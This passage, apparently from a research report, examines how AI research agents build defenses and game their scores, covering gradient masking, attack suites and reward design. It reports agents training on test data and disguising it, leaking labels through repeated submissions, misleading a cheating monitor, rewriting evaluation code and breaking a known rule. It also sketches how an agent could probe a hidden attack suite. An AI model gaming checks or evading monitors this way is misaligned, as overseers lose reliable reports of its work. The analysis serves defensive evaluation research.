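Chen and colleagues also looked for deliberate cheating. After each run, a monitor read the full record of every attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the flagged attempts. The review confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%.

In 26 of the 39 flagged attempts, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts, the agent wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved methods. Some attempts involved more than one of these behaviors. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard.

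The 2.4% figure is not an estimate of how often agents build degenerate defenses. The monitor looked for reasoning or actions directed at cheating, but an agent can fit a benchmark's style while following every rule. The three jailbreak teams alone proposed 1,188 methods, so the count also seems to leave out the single-benchmark teams, where the overfitting was worst.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat still tend to show up in its reasoning. Anthropic warns that this might not be true of future models.

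### What stored attacks leave untested

Gradient masking would not have raised these agents' scores, because the evaluator did not need gradients through the submitted model to score jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some of the jailbreak prompts contain suffixes from a gradient-based attack, but researchers had computed them on other models, and the evaluator only replayed them. The study therefore does not indicate what the same agents would do if their defenses were scored against PGD attacks.

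The submission rules also excluded most defenses that need extra code. A method is a program that trains the target model and returns its weights, which the evaluator then loads. The rules do list "decoding-time changes" among the permitted methods, but Chen and colleagues don't explain how weights alone could carry such a change. About a quarter of the methods used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal values in a chosen direction. The winning sycophancy method used steering only to produce better training examples. An agent probably couldn't have placed a phrase filter or a random rewording step in front of the model.

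No attacker adapted to the winning methods either. The Petri auditor invents new scenarios, but it does not search for the best attack on a particular defense. The agents' jailbreak defenses combine safety fine-tuning with edits to the direction in the model's internal values that controls refusal. They belong to the same broad family as the three attack-trained defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke, so they would probably fall to a determined attacker too. Still, they beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark, which is an improvement over what the single-benchmark teams achieved.

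Adding agents may not make up for a weak suite. For each type of failure, the agents mostly settled on one training method from the published literature. On sycophancy, for instance, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If the leading published defense for a failure were degenerate but scored well on the suite, a team like this would probably refine that defense in parallel.

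### Agents that rewrite the code around a model

Two other studies from 2026 gave agents more freedom. In both, a language model wrote an assistant's run-time defenses, including controls on what the assistant reads and which of its actions go through. Both studies also used text attacks.

In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite all the code around GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 could not build on versions that lost too much performance on ordinary tasks. On a benchmark of prompt injections, the attack success rate fell from 50.4% to 3.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 45.0% to 46.7%.

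Wang and colleagues also searched for new injections and collected 82 that worked without spoiling the user's task. When they replayed these on four versions of the code, 43 worked against all four. This is not a normal success rate, because the 82 were chosen for having already succeeded once, but it suggests that different versions shared weaknesses that the original benchmark missed.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues ran several human-built defenses on the same benchmark, where legitimate tasks can depend on instructions in outside material. CaMeL had an ASR of zero but completed none of the 60 ordinary tasks, while the undefended assistant completed 27. AgentWatcher also had an ASR of zero and completed 23 ordinary tasks, so it would pass a lenient utility gate. But under attack, it completed only 53 of 560 tasks, compared with 202 for the undefended assistant.

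An agent-written defense had a more extreme version of the same problem. In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) had four models write and revise defenses based on records of earlier failures. The attacks in this comparison were malicious entries in the assistant's memory.

| Model that wrote the defense | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
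| No defense | 57.8% | 88.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.3% | 96.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 74.1% | 96.4% | 13.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 85.9% | 94.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.2% | 94.9% | 20.3% |

With GPT-5.5's defense, the assistant completed more ordinary tasks than it did with no defense, so a normal utility gate would accept the defense. But under attack, the assistant almost never finished the user's task. A gate has to measure usefulness under attack to catch this. The other three models avoided the problem, so an agent with this much freedom can also write defenses that preserve usefulness.

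Ruan and colleagues also tested a defense written by GLM-5.2 against an attacker that revised its request after seeing the assistant's response. The defense had reduced the ASR on stored malicious requests from 66.0% to 15.4%. Against the adaptive attacker, the ASR was 36.1% without the defense and 26.5% with it. These last two percentages are consistent with a test of 83 scenarios, in which case successful attacks would have fallen from 30 to 22, a difference that could be chance. The adaptive attacker was also fairly weak, since it succeeded less often against the undefended assistant than the stored requests did.

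No published experiment appears to have given a research agent both a gradient-based attack suite and the freedom to edit inference code, the setting in which human researchers most often masked gradients. A basic version of the experiment would take little compute. An agent could defend a small image classifier and be scored on the classifier's accuracy under PGD, while the experimenters attack each submission with methods adapted to it and keep those results from the agent.

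## Case reports of research agents gaming their scores

The closest evidence of how an agent would behave if gradient-based attacks scored its defenses comes from agents that worked on other problems. Several of them gamed their scores. Some left signs that they knew they were doing so, while others seem to have followed a promising idea without noticing that it exploited the scoring. A developer can monitor an agent for signs of deliberate cheating, but those signs would be absent if the agent reached a degenerate defense through honest search.

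### Anthropic's weak-to-strong agents

Wen and colleagues set their agents a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

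$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}(\text{student})-\mathrm{acc}(\text{teacher})}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{student trained on correct labels})-\mathrm{acc}(\text{teacher})}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 75% with only the teacher's help has a PGR of 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents never had the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and receive a PGR each time.

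The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. A second task was to judge whether solutions to math problems were right. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could label the solutions by majority vote and ignore the teacher. A third task was to judge computer code. Wen and colleagues had collected solutions from many language models so that no single model's style would reveal which solutions were correct. An agent learned to sort the solutions by the model that wrote them, and then worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Other agents wrote tests and ran the code.

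Two more hacks used the scoring server. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the highest-scoring model, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also recovered test labels from changes in the score. With 1,000 test items and the accuracies in the example above, changing one prediction moves the PGR up or down by 0.005, and the direction reveals the correct label. The agents did this for the five predictions they were least sure of.

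The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Capping submissions suppressed the hacks only when the cap was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any cap loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and used the same hacks.

An agent can game an attack suite in a similar way. Suppose the suite holds 500 hidden prompts and the agent resubmits its filter each time it adds a blocked phrase. If the model's answers don't vary between runs, a drop in the ASR of 0.2 percentage points, or one prompt, means the new phrase blocked a hidden attack. The agent can build a list of phrases this way without seeing any of the prompts.

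According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries. They also tried the two best methods from the chat task on the math and code tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which is still about double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. The best method therefore worked beyond one dataset, but the 0.97 score is probably somewhat inflated because submissions were unlimited.

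When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic says this was the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical post, the tested method had a PGR of 0.78, so the test doesn't show whether the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have transferred. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to get a strong enough signal out of the larger model. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data.

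For anyone who plans to audit defenses, the most worrying observation is that the shortcuts on math and code also did well on test problems that came from a different distribution and were harder than the training problems. The most common answer is often right on competition problems too. Similarly, a filter fitted to the style of one attack suite might pass a test on new attacks that share that style.

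### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave agents a more open assignment. Each agent received a small base model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and had ten hours on one GPU to raise the model's score on a given benchmark as high as possible. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered subjects such as math, programming and health advice. The agents could choose any training method and search the web for data. They were not allowed to train on the benchmark's test data, change the evaluation code or start from a different model.

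Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions tuned by the models' developers. The ICML 2026 version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent. The agents have since improved. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for three of the four base models. On one of them, Qwen3-4B, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the developer's own version. The agent's model did better than the developer's at calling software functions, scoring 93.5% to the developer's 84.0%.

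A language model read the code from each run and flagged violations, and a flagged run received only the base model's score. In one set of runs it flagged test data in the training material 23 times, across five agents. Rank and colleagues describe several kinds of gaming in detail:

| What the agent did | Did it break a stated rule? | Sign that the agent knew |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 trained on a science test, repeating every question ten times | Yes | A code comment about overfitting to the test |
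| Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from a test and renamed the functions | Yes | The new names hid the copying |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on the test questions for function calling | Yes | None, since the questions were in a subset labeled "train" |
| Opus 4.6 used a public dataset that contained problems derived from a test | Yes | None reported |
| Opus 4.6 studied the model's errors on specific test items and wrote training data to fix them | Unclear | It worked from the item numbers |
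| Gemini 3 Pro changed its model's configuration so that the evaluation would use a different prompt format | Not literally | It described the change in its final message |

Other violations came after repeated failure. Kimi K2.5 couldn't get its training to work, so it submitted the developer's finished model and said so in a note in the code. About two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid service to generate training data. At about seven hours, after several failed attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the agent could see.

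Opus 4.6 had the most flags, 12 in 84 runs (14%), but the rate varied widely between tasks. Eight of the flags came from HumanEval, a programming benchmark that accounted for only 12 of the runs. If each flag refers to a separate run, the agent broke the rules in two-thirds of its HumanEval runs and in 4 of the other 72. It was never flagged on one of the four base models, so the eight HumanEval violations all occurred in the nine HumanEval runs on the other three.

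Rank and colleagues conclude from Opus 4.6's record that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. This is plausible, but their results support it only weakly, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with an average of 21.6% and was never flagged.

The most extreme case happened outside these experiments. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing took benchmark answers from the AI company Hugging Face, according to OpenAI (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). *Security incident disclosure* reported the break-in before anyone had identified the models.

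### What a cheating monitor looks for

The judge in PostTrainBench checked whether each run's code trained on the benchmark's data and whether it used only the permitted model. An agent that defends an image classifier by compressing each picture before classification would rightly pass both checks, even if the compression does nothing except stop PGD from finding a gradient. Adding a check for tampering with the evaluation would not help, because the attack code runs unmodified.

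A defense that masks gradients can also leave no sign that the agent meant to cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating with the help of a monitor, but that monitor would probably not have flagged an agent that added compression in good faith.

Majority voting is a respectable way to get correct answers to math problems. It was a hack in this case only because Wen and colleagues wanted to know how well a student can learn from a weak teacher, and the PGR did not capture that purpose. Whether input compression is a sensible precaution or a hack likewise depends on the threat model, which can't be determined from the code alone.

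Honest search may produce more degenerate defenses than deliberate cheating does, because cheating requires the agent to break a rule, which its training may have made it reluctant to do, while adding a preprocessing step breaks no rule. A monitor is still worth having because it removes the cruder hacks and takes few resources, but someone also has to test the defense itself by attacking it.

### Errors that reviewers miss

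Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that human reviewers would catch less of what a cheating monitor misses than one might hope. Writing at the UK's AI Security Institute, they consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make their successors safe. They argue that even if the agents are not trying to sabotage this research, training them on human approval concentrates the remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to notice.

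Suppose agents produce 100 flawed defenses, half with an obvious flaw that reviewers catch 90% of the time and half with a subtle one that they catch 10% of the time. Review removes 45 of the obvious cases and 5 of the subtle ones. This halves the number of flawed defenses, but 45 of the remaining 50 have subtle flaws, so a second review of the same quality would catch only 18% of them, compared with 50% in the first. If the reviewers' verdicts also train the agents, the agents will learn to avoid obvious flaws but will have little reason to avoid subtle ones.

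Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes unlike those of human researchers, and that agents with the same weights tend to make the same mistakes. Ten such agents that all report a robust defense may provide little more evidence than one. The paper also distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts can readily agree on whether an answer is correct, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria. Its argument is about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong.

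A program computes the attack success rate by running the attacks and counting the successes, so a persuasive write-up cannot change it. Wen and colleagues chose their problem partly because it has an objective score, and Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

But this reply defends only the count. In the example, the attack suite now replaces the reviewer, and its blind spots are the attacks it leaves out. Agents discard defenses that fail against the suite and keep those that fail only against other attacks, so the remaining weaknesses are ones the suite doesn't test for. A fixed suite may be worse than a panel of reviewers in this respect, because reviewers have different blind spots while the suite has the same ones every time. If the agents also choose the attacks, as Bowkis and colleagues expect them to do with safety measures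 in general, a flaw in that choice affects every defense they then optimize against those attacks.

Someone also has to judge whether a higher score reflects a more robust model. Bowkis and colleagues list this among the fuzzy tasks left to humans when agents optimize a metric. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem by calling their own evaluations proxies for how a model would behave in use.

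The argument is weaker, though, for adversarial robustness than for alignment as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about properties that nobody can test safely, because testing them would mean deploying a dangerous system and seeing what it does. Attacking an image classifier in a laboratory is harmless, and a single image that fools it within the threat model refutes a claim of perfect robustness. But concluding that a defense is robust after several attacks have failed still requires judging how good those attacks were.

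### Would knowing the literature help?

A research agent built on a current language model was probably trained on text about gradient masking, and it can look up what it doesn't know. PostTrainBench gives some evidence of how agents use such knowledge. In one run, Opus 4.5 wrote a filter to remove any training example that contained one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval. In other runs, Opus 4.6 used its knowledge of the same benchmark to copy the problems and disguise them.

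Agents that knew a rule did not always recognize when they were breaking it. GPT models wrote in their notes that they should avoid leaking evaluation data, yet GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on test questions because they carried the wrong label. Gradient masking is harder to recognize than test data, so an agent could intend to avoid it and still add a step without checking the step's effect on the gradient.

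Agents' behavior may depend heavily on their instructions. When Rank and colleagues used simpler prompts, one agent rewrote the evaluation software to inflate its score and another downloaded a finished model. The researchers responded by adding more explicit rules and the judge, but the final prompt still included the instruction to achieve "maximum performance" on the named benchmark. An agent told to maximize robust accuracy under PGD has a reason to treat papers on broken defenses as a list of techniques that work against PGD, while one told that experts will attack its defense with their own methods has a reason to read the same papers as warnings. This is speculation, since nobody appears to have compared the two instructions.

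Every agent in PostTrainBench relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, the standard method of training on example answers, and spent its effort on the data and settings. This is encouraging, because an agent that defaults to standard practice in the same way would probably begin an image defense with adversarial training, which has the best record there. The danger would come later, when the agent starts changing the method and keeps whatever raises the score.

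### Why these cases give no rate

PostTrainBench reports the share of runs in which its judge flagged an agent, but most of the other cases come without a rate. Wen and colleagues describe each hack but don't report how many attempts used it, and a striking hack is more likely to appear in a paper than an uneventful run. Even the 14% rate for Opus 4.6 depends on the mix of tasks, as the gap between HumanEval and the other benchmarks shows. Rank and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge may have missed some violations and flagged some runs that broke no rules.

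Controlled tests can produce higher figures. Bowkis and colleagues cite an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%. An agent asked for a defense that no known method can provide might be in a similar position, but most research tasks allow at least some honest progress.

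These figures do not measure how often agents build degenerate defenses, because none of the agents was building a defense against adaptive attackers. Counting flagged runs would not give that rate either, since a monitor may never flag a defense that relies on gradient masking.

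## Rewards based on more attacks and on checks for masking

A monitor that reads an agent's code and notes may approve a defense that masks gradients, so masking must not increase the agent's reward. The easiest change is to keep the attack suite fixed but include a wider range of attacks, so that others still work when a trick stops one. A developer can also reject defenses that are hard to attack, or lower the score when the results look like masking. Researchers have tried versions of all three on image classifiers.

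### AutoAttack

The usual wide suite for image classifiers is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings on every defense:

- Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss. This version of PGD starts with steps of twice the allowed change. If too few recent steps raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
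- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, for up to 5,000 queries. It reads only the classifier's scores, so a missing or misleading gradient cannot stop it.

The second attack's loss is a ratio. If *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ are the three highest class scores and the classifier is right, the basic form is

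$$-\frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}$$

Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do scores of 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000. Rescaling the final layer therefore doesn't help against this attack.

The four attacks fail on different defenses. These are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, with changes of about 8 levels out of 255:

| Defense | Auto-PGD, ordinary loss | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
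|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-set training | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| *k*-Winners-Take-All | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Jacobian regularization | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

Only adversarial training gets similar results from all four. Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack, ran it on 49 published deterministic networks and measured a lower robust accuracy than the networks' designers had reported for 48 of them. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Nobody had adjusted the attacks to any of these defenses, so a reward based on AutoAttack would have removed much of the reward an agent could gain by masking gradients.

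### RobustBench and its entry rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that scores classifiers with AutoAttack. A classifier may enter only if its gradients are generally nonzero, it always gives the same output for the same input, and it runs no optimization loop while classifying. These rules roughly match the three types of obfuscated gradients. They also exclude some legitimate randomized defenses. The organizers accept this exclusion because no standard attack is reliable against them.

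Later work supports the rule against loops. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine defenses that adjust the picture or the network during classification. All nine were less robust than reported. The measured robustness of one fell from 51.0% to 3.7%, and four made the underlying network easier to fool.

The leaderboard also flags an entry if Square Attack, which uses random search, lowers the entry's robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Random search should find little that the gradient attacks missed. The rule came from the *k*-Winners-Take-All entry, where Square Attack lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered the entry's accuracy further, from 18.5% to 7.4%.

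As of April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 tested against changes of up to 8 levels. The best had 73.7% robust accuracy, compared with 44.0% for Mądry and colleagues' original network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the best robust accuracy was 42.7%.

### Defenses that passed and then fell

The network with the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10, 75.3%, adds a step called MeanSparse to the 73.7% network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls this network the most robust. MeanSparse replaces internal values that are close to their average with the average, which removes the gradient there. Auto-PGD combined with BPDA lowers the network's accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse.

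The leaderboards contain four such cases, in which someone added a component to a robust network:

| Added component | Without it, AutoAttack | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.58% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

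All four additions raised the AutoAttack score, so an agent rewarded for that score would have kept them all. But in each case the best known robust accuracy is lower with the addition than without it. Perhaps nobody has attacked the original networks as hard, so the additions may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness by much more when a defense uses randomness. "Ensemble everything everywhere" classifies noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the answers of several layers with an operation called CrossMax. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 10.9% under the researchers' own attacks. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 47.9% and 13.6%. Their main method was to replace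 CrossMax with a simple average, compute adversarial examples on that version and use them against the real defense. They tested only 100 pictures per dataset, but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

The first version of their report had a bug that made the changes ten times larger than the threat model allowed, and one of the defense's designers found it. A similar bug in the code that computes an agent's reward would penalize sound defenses, so the evaluator needs a separate program to check that every adversarial example stays within the limit.

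### Searching over attack components

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that assembles attacks from known parts. It chooses among eight attack algorithms, varies their settings and losses, and can delete a network layer or apply BPDA to it. The program first looks for a simplified copy of the network that is easier to attack. It then tries 64 candidate attacks on 100 pictures, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of pictures and repeats until one attack is left. The final attack is normally a sequence of three attacks chosen this way.

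On ten of 24 defenses, the program found adversarial examples for 3.0% to 50.8% more of the pictures than AutoAttack did. The largest difference was for a defense that detects adversarial examples, whose robust accuracy fell from 77.6% to 26.9%. For five adversarially trained networks from the top of RobustBench, robust accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. AutoAttack is thus accurate for variants of adversarial training but much less reliable for the new kinds of defense that a developer might hope to get from a research agent.

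The program's results also depended on compute. *k*-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training had 64.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 4 levels. The program lowered this only to 63.6% with its normal time limit, but to 17.7% with a much longer one. A developer who has to score thousands of submissions would be tempted to use the shorter limit.

### Five warning signs as a penalty

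A developer could also penalize results that suggest masking. Athalye and colleagues list five:

1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An iterative attack should do at least as well, so it is probably stuck.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones, even though a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker does.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change sometimes fail. They should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole picture.
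4. Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

The signs of masking that involve one-step attacks, black-box attacks and random sampling add little to a wide suite of attacks. Suppose PGD succeeds on 5% of pictures and random search on 60%. A reward based on the worst case is already down to 0.40. A penalty for the difference between the two success rates would lower it further, but the agent could avoid the penalty by making PGD work again, which would leave the reward at 0.40 or less, or by making random search fail too, which could raise the reward to 0.95.

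The other two signs use changes larger than the threat model allows, so they add evidence beyond the score. They would have exposed the 2020 defense that was still nearly 40% accurate when every pixel could change by half of its range. But a defense can have useful gradients for large changes and useless ones for small changes. Attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere" with no limit on the size of the change produced pictures with recognizable features of the target class, which seemed to be evidence against masking. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss surface within the limit was full of spikes.

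Athalye and colleagues warned that the five signs might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat their absence as proof that a defense does not mask gradients. Popovic and colleagues tested this with Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds noise to a network and learns how much to add. It shows none of the five signs. These are robust accuracies for one version, on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes:

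| Largest change | No noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, PGD averaged over 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4 levels | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

In all 16 configurations that Popovic and colleagues tested, the noise raised accuracy under ordinary PGD, but an averaged attack lowered it below the network's accuracy without noise. They recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist, though they expect it would still miss some cases.

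### Planting a weakness

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a stricter check that tests the attack instead of looking for symptoms of masking. For each picture, they sample points well inside the allowed range and points at its edge, then retrain the network's last layer to put the two groups in different classes. This makes the edge points adversarial examples, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support any claim about the original defense. They also try random guessing to check that the planted examples aren't too easy to find.

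The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke those defenses passed. The evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" found the planted examples in only 60% of cases. A developer could give no reward to any defense on which the suite fails the test. This would also reject some robust networks that are merely hard to attack, but agents would no longer be rewarded for disabling the suite.

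Passing the test does not prove that a defense is robust. Retraining the last layer can remove masking located there, so the suite might find every planted example and still miss the real ones. Zimmermann and colleagues also say that unusual defenses may need their own version of the test.

### Why a check weakens once it affects the reward

The five signs describe defenses whose designers mostly weren't trying to avoid those signs. Suppose a check catches 80% of masked defenses like these. If an agent tries ten masked defenses, each with an independent 20% chance of passing the check, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With twenty, it is 99%. If one that passes scores higher than the agent's unmasked defenses, an agent that submits its highest-scoring defense will submit a masked one, even if it doesn't understand the check.

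Carlini and colleagues similarly think there are probably completely ineffective defenses that satisfy every item on their own, longer evaluation checklist. They also think that following the list blindly would do more harm than good. If the checklist is part of the reward, an agent can earn that part whether or not its defense works.

### Mean, geometric mean and worst case

The benefit of adding attacks depends on how the developer combines their results. Suppose a suite has three attacks, and the developer measures the share of attempts that a defense blocks for each:

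| Shares blocked | Mean | Geometric mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

An attacker who picks the best of the three attacks succeeds every time against the first defense, 90% of the time against the second and 60% of the time against the third. The mean nevertheless scores the first defense above the third. The geometric mean, which Chen and colleagues used for their agents, gives the first defense zero but still ranks the second above the third, and only the worst-case score puts all three in the correct order.

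Even the worst attack's average is too generous if the attacker can try several attacks on the same picture. Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst case separately for each picture:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\;\min_{a\in S} f(a(x))$$

Here *N* is the number of pictures, and *f* is 1 if the classifier labels the attacked picture correctly and 0 otherwise. If three attacks each succeed on a different 10% of the pictures, the worst single attack gives a score of 0.9, while this formula gives 0.7. AutoAttack uses this scoring method.

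A worst-case score gives an agent less guidance than an average. If a defense blocks only one of the three attacks, blocking a second doesn't change the score, so hill-climbing may stall. An average would reward that step, but it would also reward an agent that never blocked the third attack.

### What remains profitable

An agent gains nothing from rescaling the final layer or building a network that resists only one-step attacks when the reward uses AutoAttack, worst-case scoring and RobustBench's entry rules. The rules exclude rounding, random alterations and purification loops. A classifier that gives every image the same label still scores badly.

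An agent can still gain reward from masking if it defeats the gradient attacks and slows random search enough that the search fails within 5,000 queries. It can also gain a few points by adding masking to a network that is already robust. Detectors and randomized defenses remain a problem where the rules allow them. For language models, scoring on several benchmarks made the agents' defenses transfer better, but a filter can still fit a larger set of stored prompts.

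The remaining gap is small compared with the 50 points or more that some early defenses gained from masking, but real improvements are small too. The best 2024 entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 2.6 points more robust than the best 2023 entry. MeanSparse raised AutoAttack scores by 1.0 to 2.1 points and the neural ODE block raised them by 4.7, so an agent that starts from a strong network could gain about as much from masking as from a year of real improvement.

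## Rewards based on an attacker that adapts to each defense

AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every defense, so an agent can raise its reward by exploiting their weaknesses. A developer can instead reward the agent for how well its defense holds up against an attacker that studies it first. The agent submits a defense *D*. The attacker reads the code, runs it, and uses a fixed budget to search for the best attack the threat model allows. The agent's reward is one minus the success rate of the attack found. As with a fixed suite, part of this reward reflects robustness and the rest is a gap. Here, the gap is how far the attacker falls short of the best possible attack.

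Masking increases a defense's reward only to the extent that this attacker cannot undo it. Even an attacker that sometimes fails to undo it can make masking less rewarding than robustness. Suppose again that a robust defense earns 0.60, and that the best attack on a masked defense succeeds 90% of the time. The attacker reaches 90% if it undoes the masking and 5% if it doesn't. If it undoes the masking with probability *p*, the masked defense earns 0.95 − 0.85*p* on average, which is less than 0.60 once *p* is above about 41%.

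That threshold depends on how much real robustness an agent can still add. If an honest improvement is worth two points, as at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, masking still earns more reward when the attacker overestimates the robustness of masked defenses by three points more than that of honest ones.

### Automated attackers

Human specialists can't examine hundreds of submissions a week, though they would be the obvious attackers. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language-model agents could attack defenses instead. They collected 51 working implementations of published image defenses and asked the agents to produce adversarial examples for each. A defense counted as broken if the attack cut its accuracy by more than half. The best agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51, a little over 21%.

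The agent worked in four steps, and most defenses stopped it before the last:

| Step | Defenses on which the agent succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on a picture and read its output | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Take a single gradient step that helps the attack | 13 |
| Break the defense with repeated steps | 11 |

Of the 31 defenses the agent could run, 20 survived because a later step failed, usually because a component had no simple derivative or the gradient didn't help the attack. The agent never found the right fix for obfuscated gradients. A few of the 51 defenses are forms of adversarial training and probably survived on merit, but a reward based on this attacker would still have rewarded masking, much as one based on plain PGD does.

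It would also have rewarded awkward code. The agent couldn't get 20 of the defenses into a usable form, and no model broke any of the 16 written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of a separate set of 24 defenses that researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises, but only 13% of the real implementations. An evaluator can therefore make the attacker much stronger by requiring every submission to fit a simple template and giving no reward for a defense the attacker cannot run.

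In the ICML 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real-world defenses and the best ensemble of agents broke 37%. If the attacker in the example above had a 37% chance of seeing through a mask, the masked defense would still earn 0.64 on average, more than the honest one. The real chance was probably lower, since the agents had trouble with masked defenses in particular. But these models are all more than a year old.

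Newer agents have done much better at a related task. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) had agents write and improve attack algorithms for language models. The agents started with 33 published methods and their results. About a hundred times, they proposed a variant and received its score under a fixed compute budget. Both targets below are models that companies built for security. GPT-OSS-Safeguard classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Meta-SecAlign was trained to resist prompt injection.

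| Target | Test | Best existing method | Best agent-written method |
|---|---|---|---|
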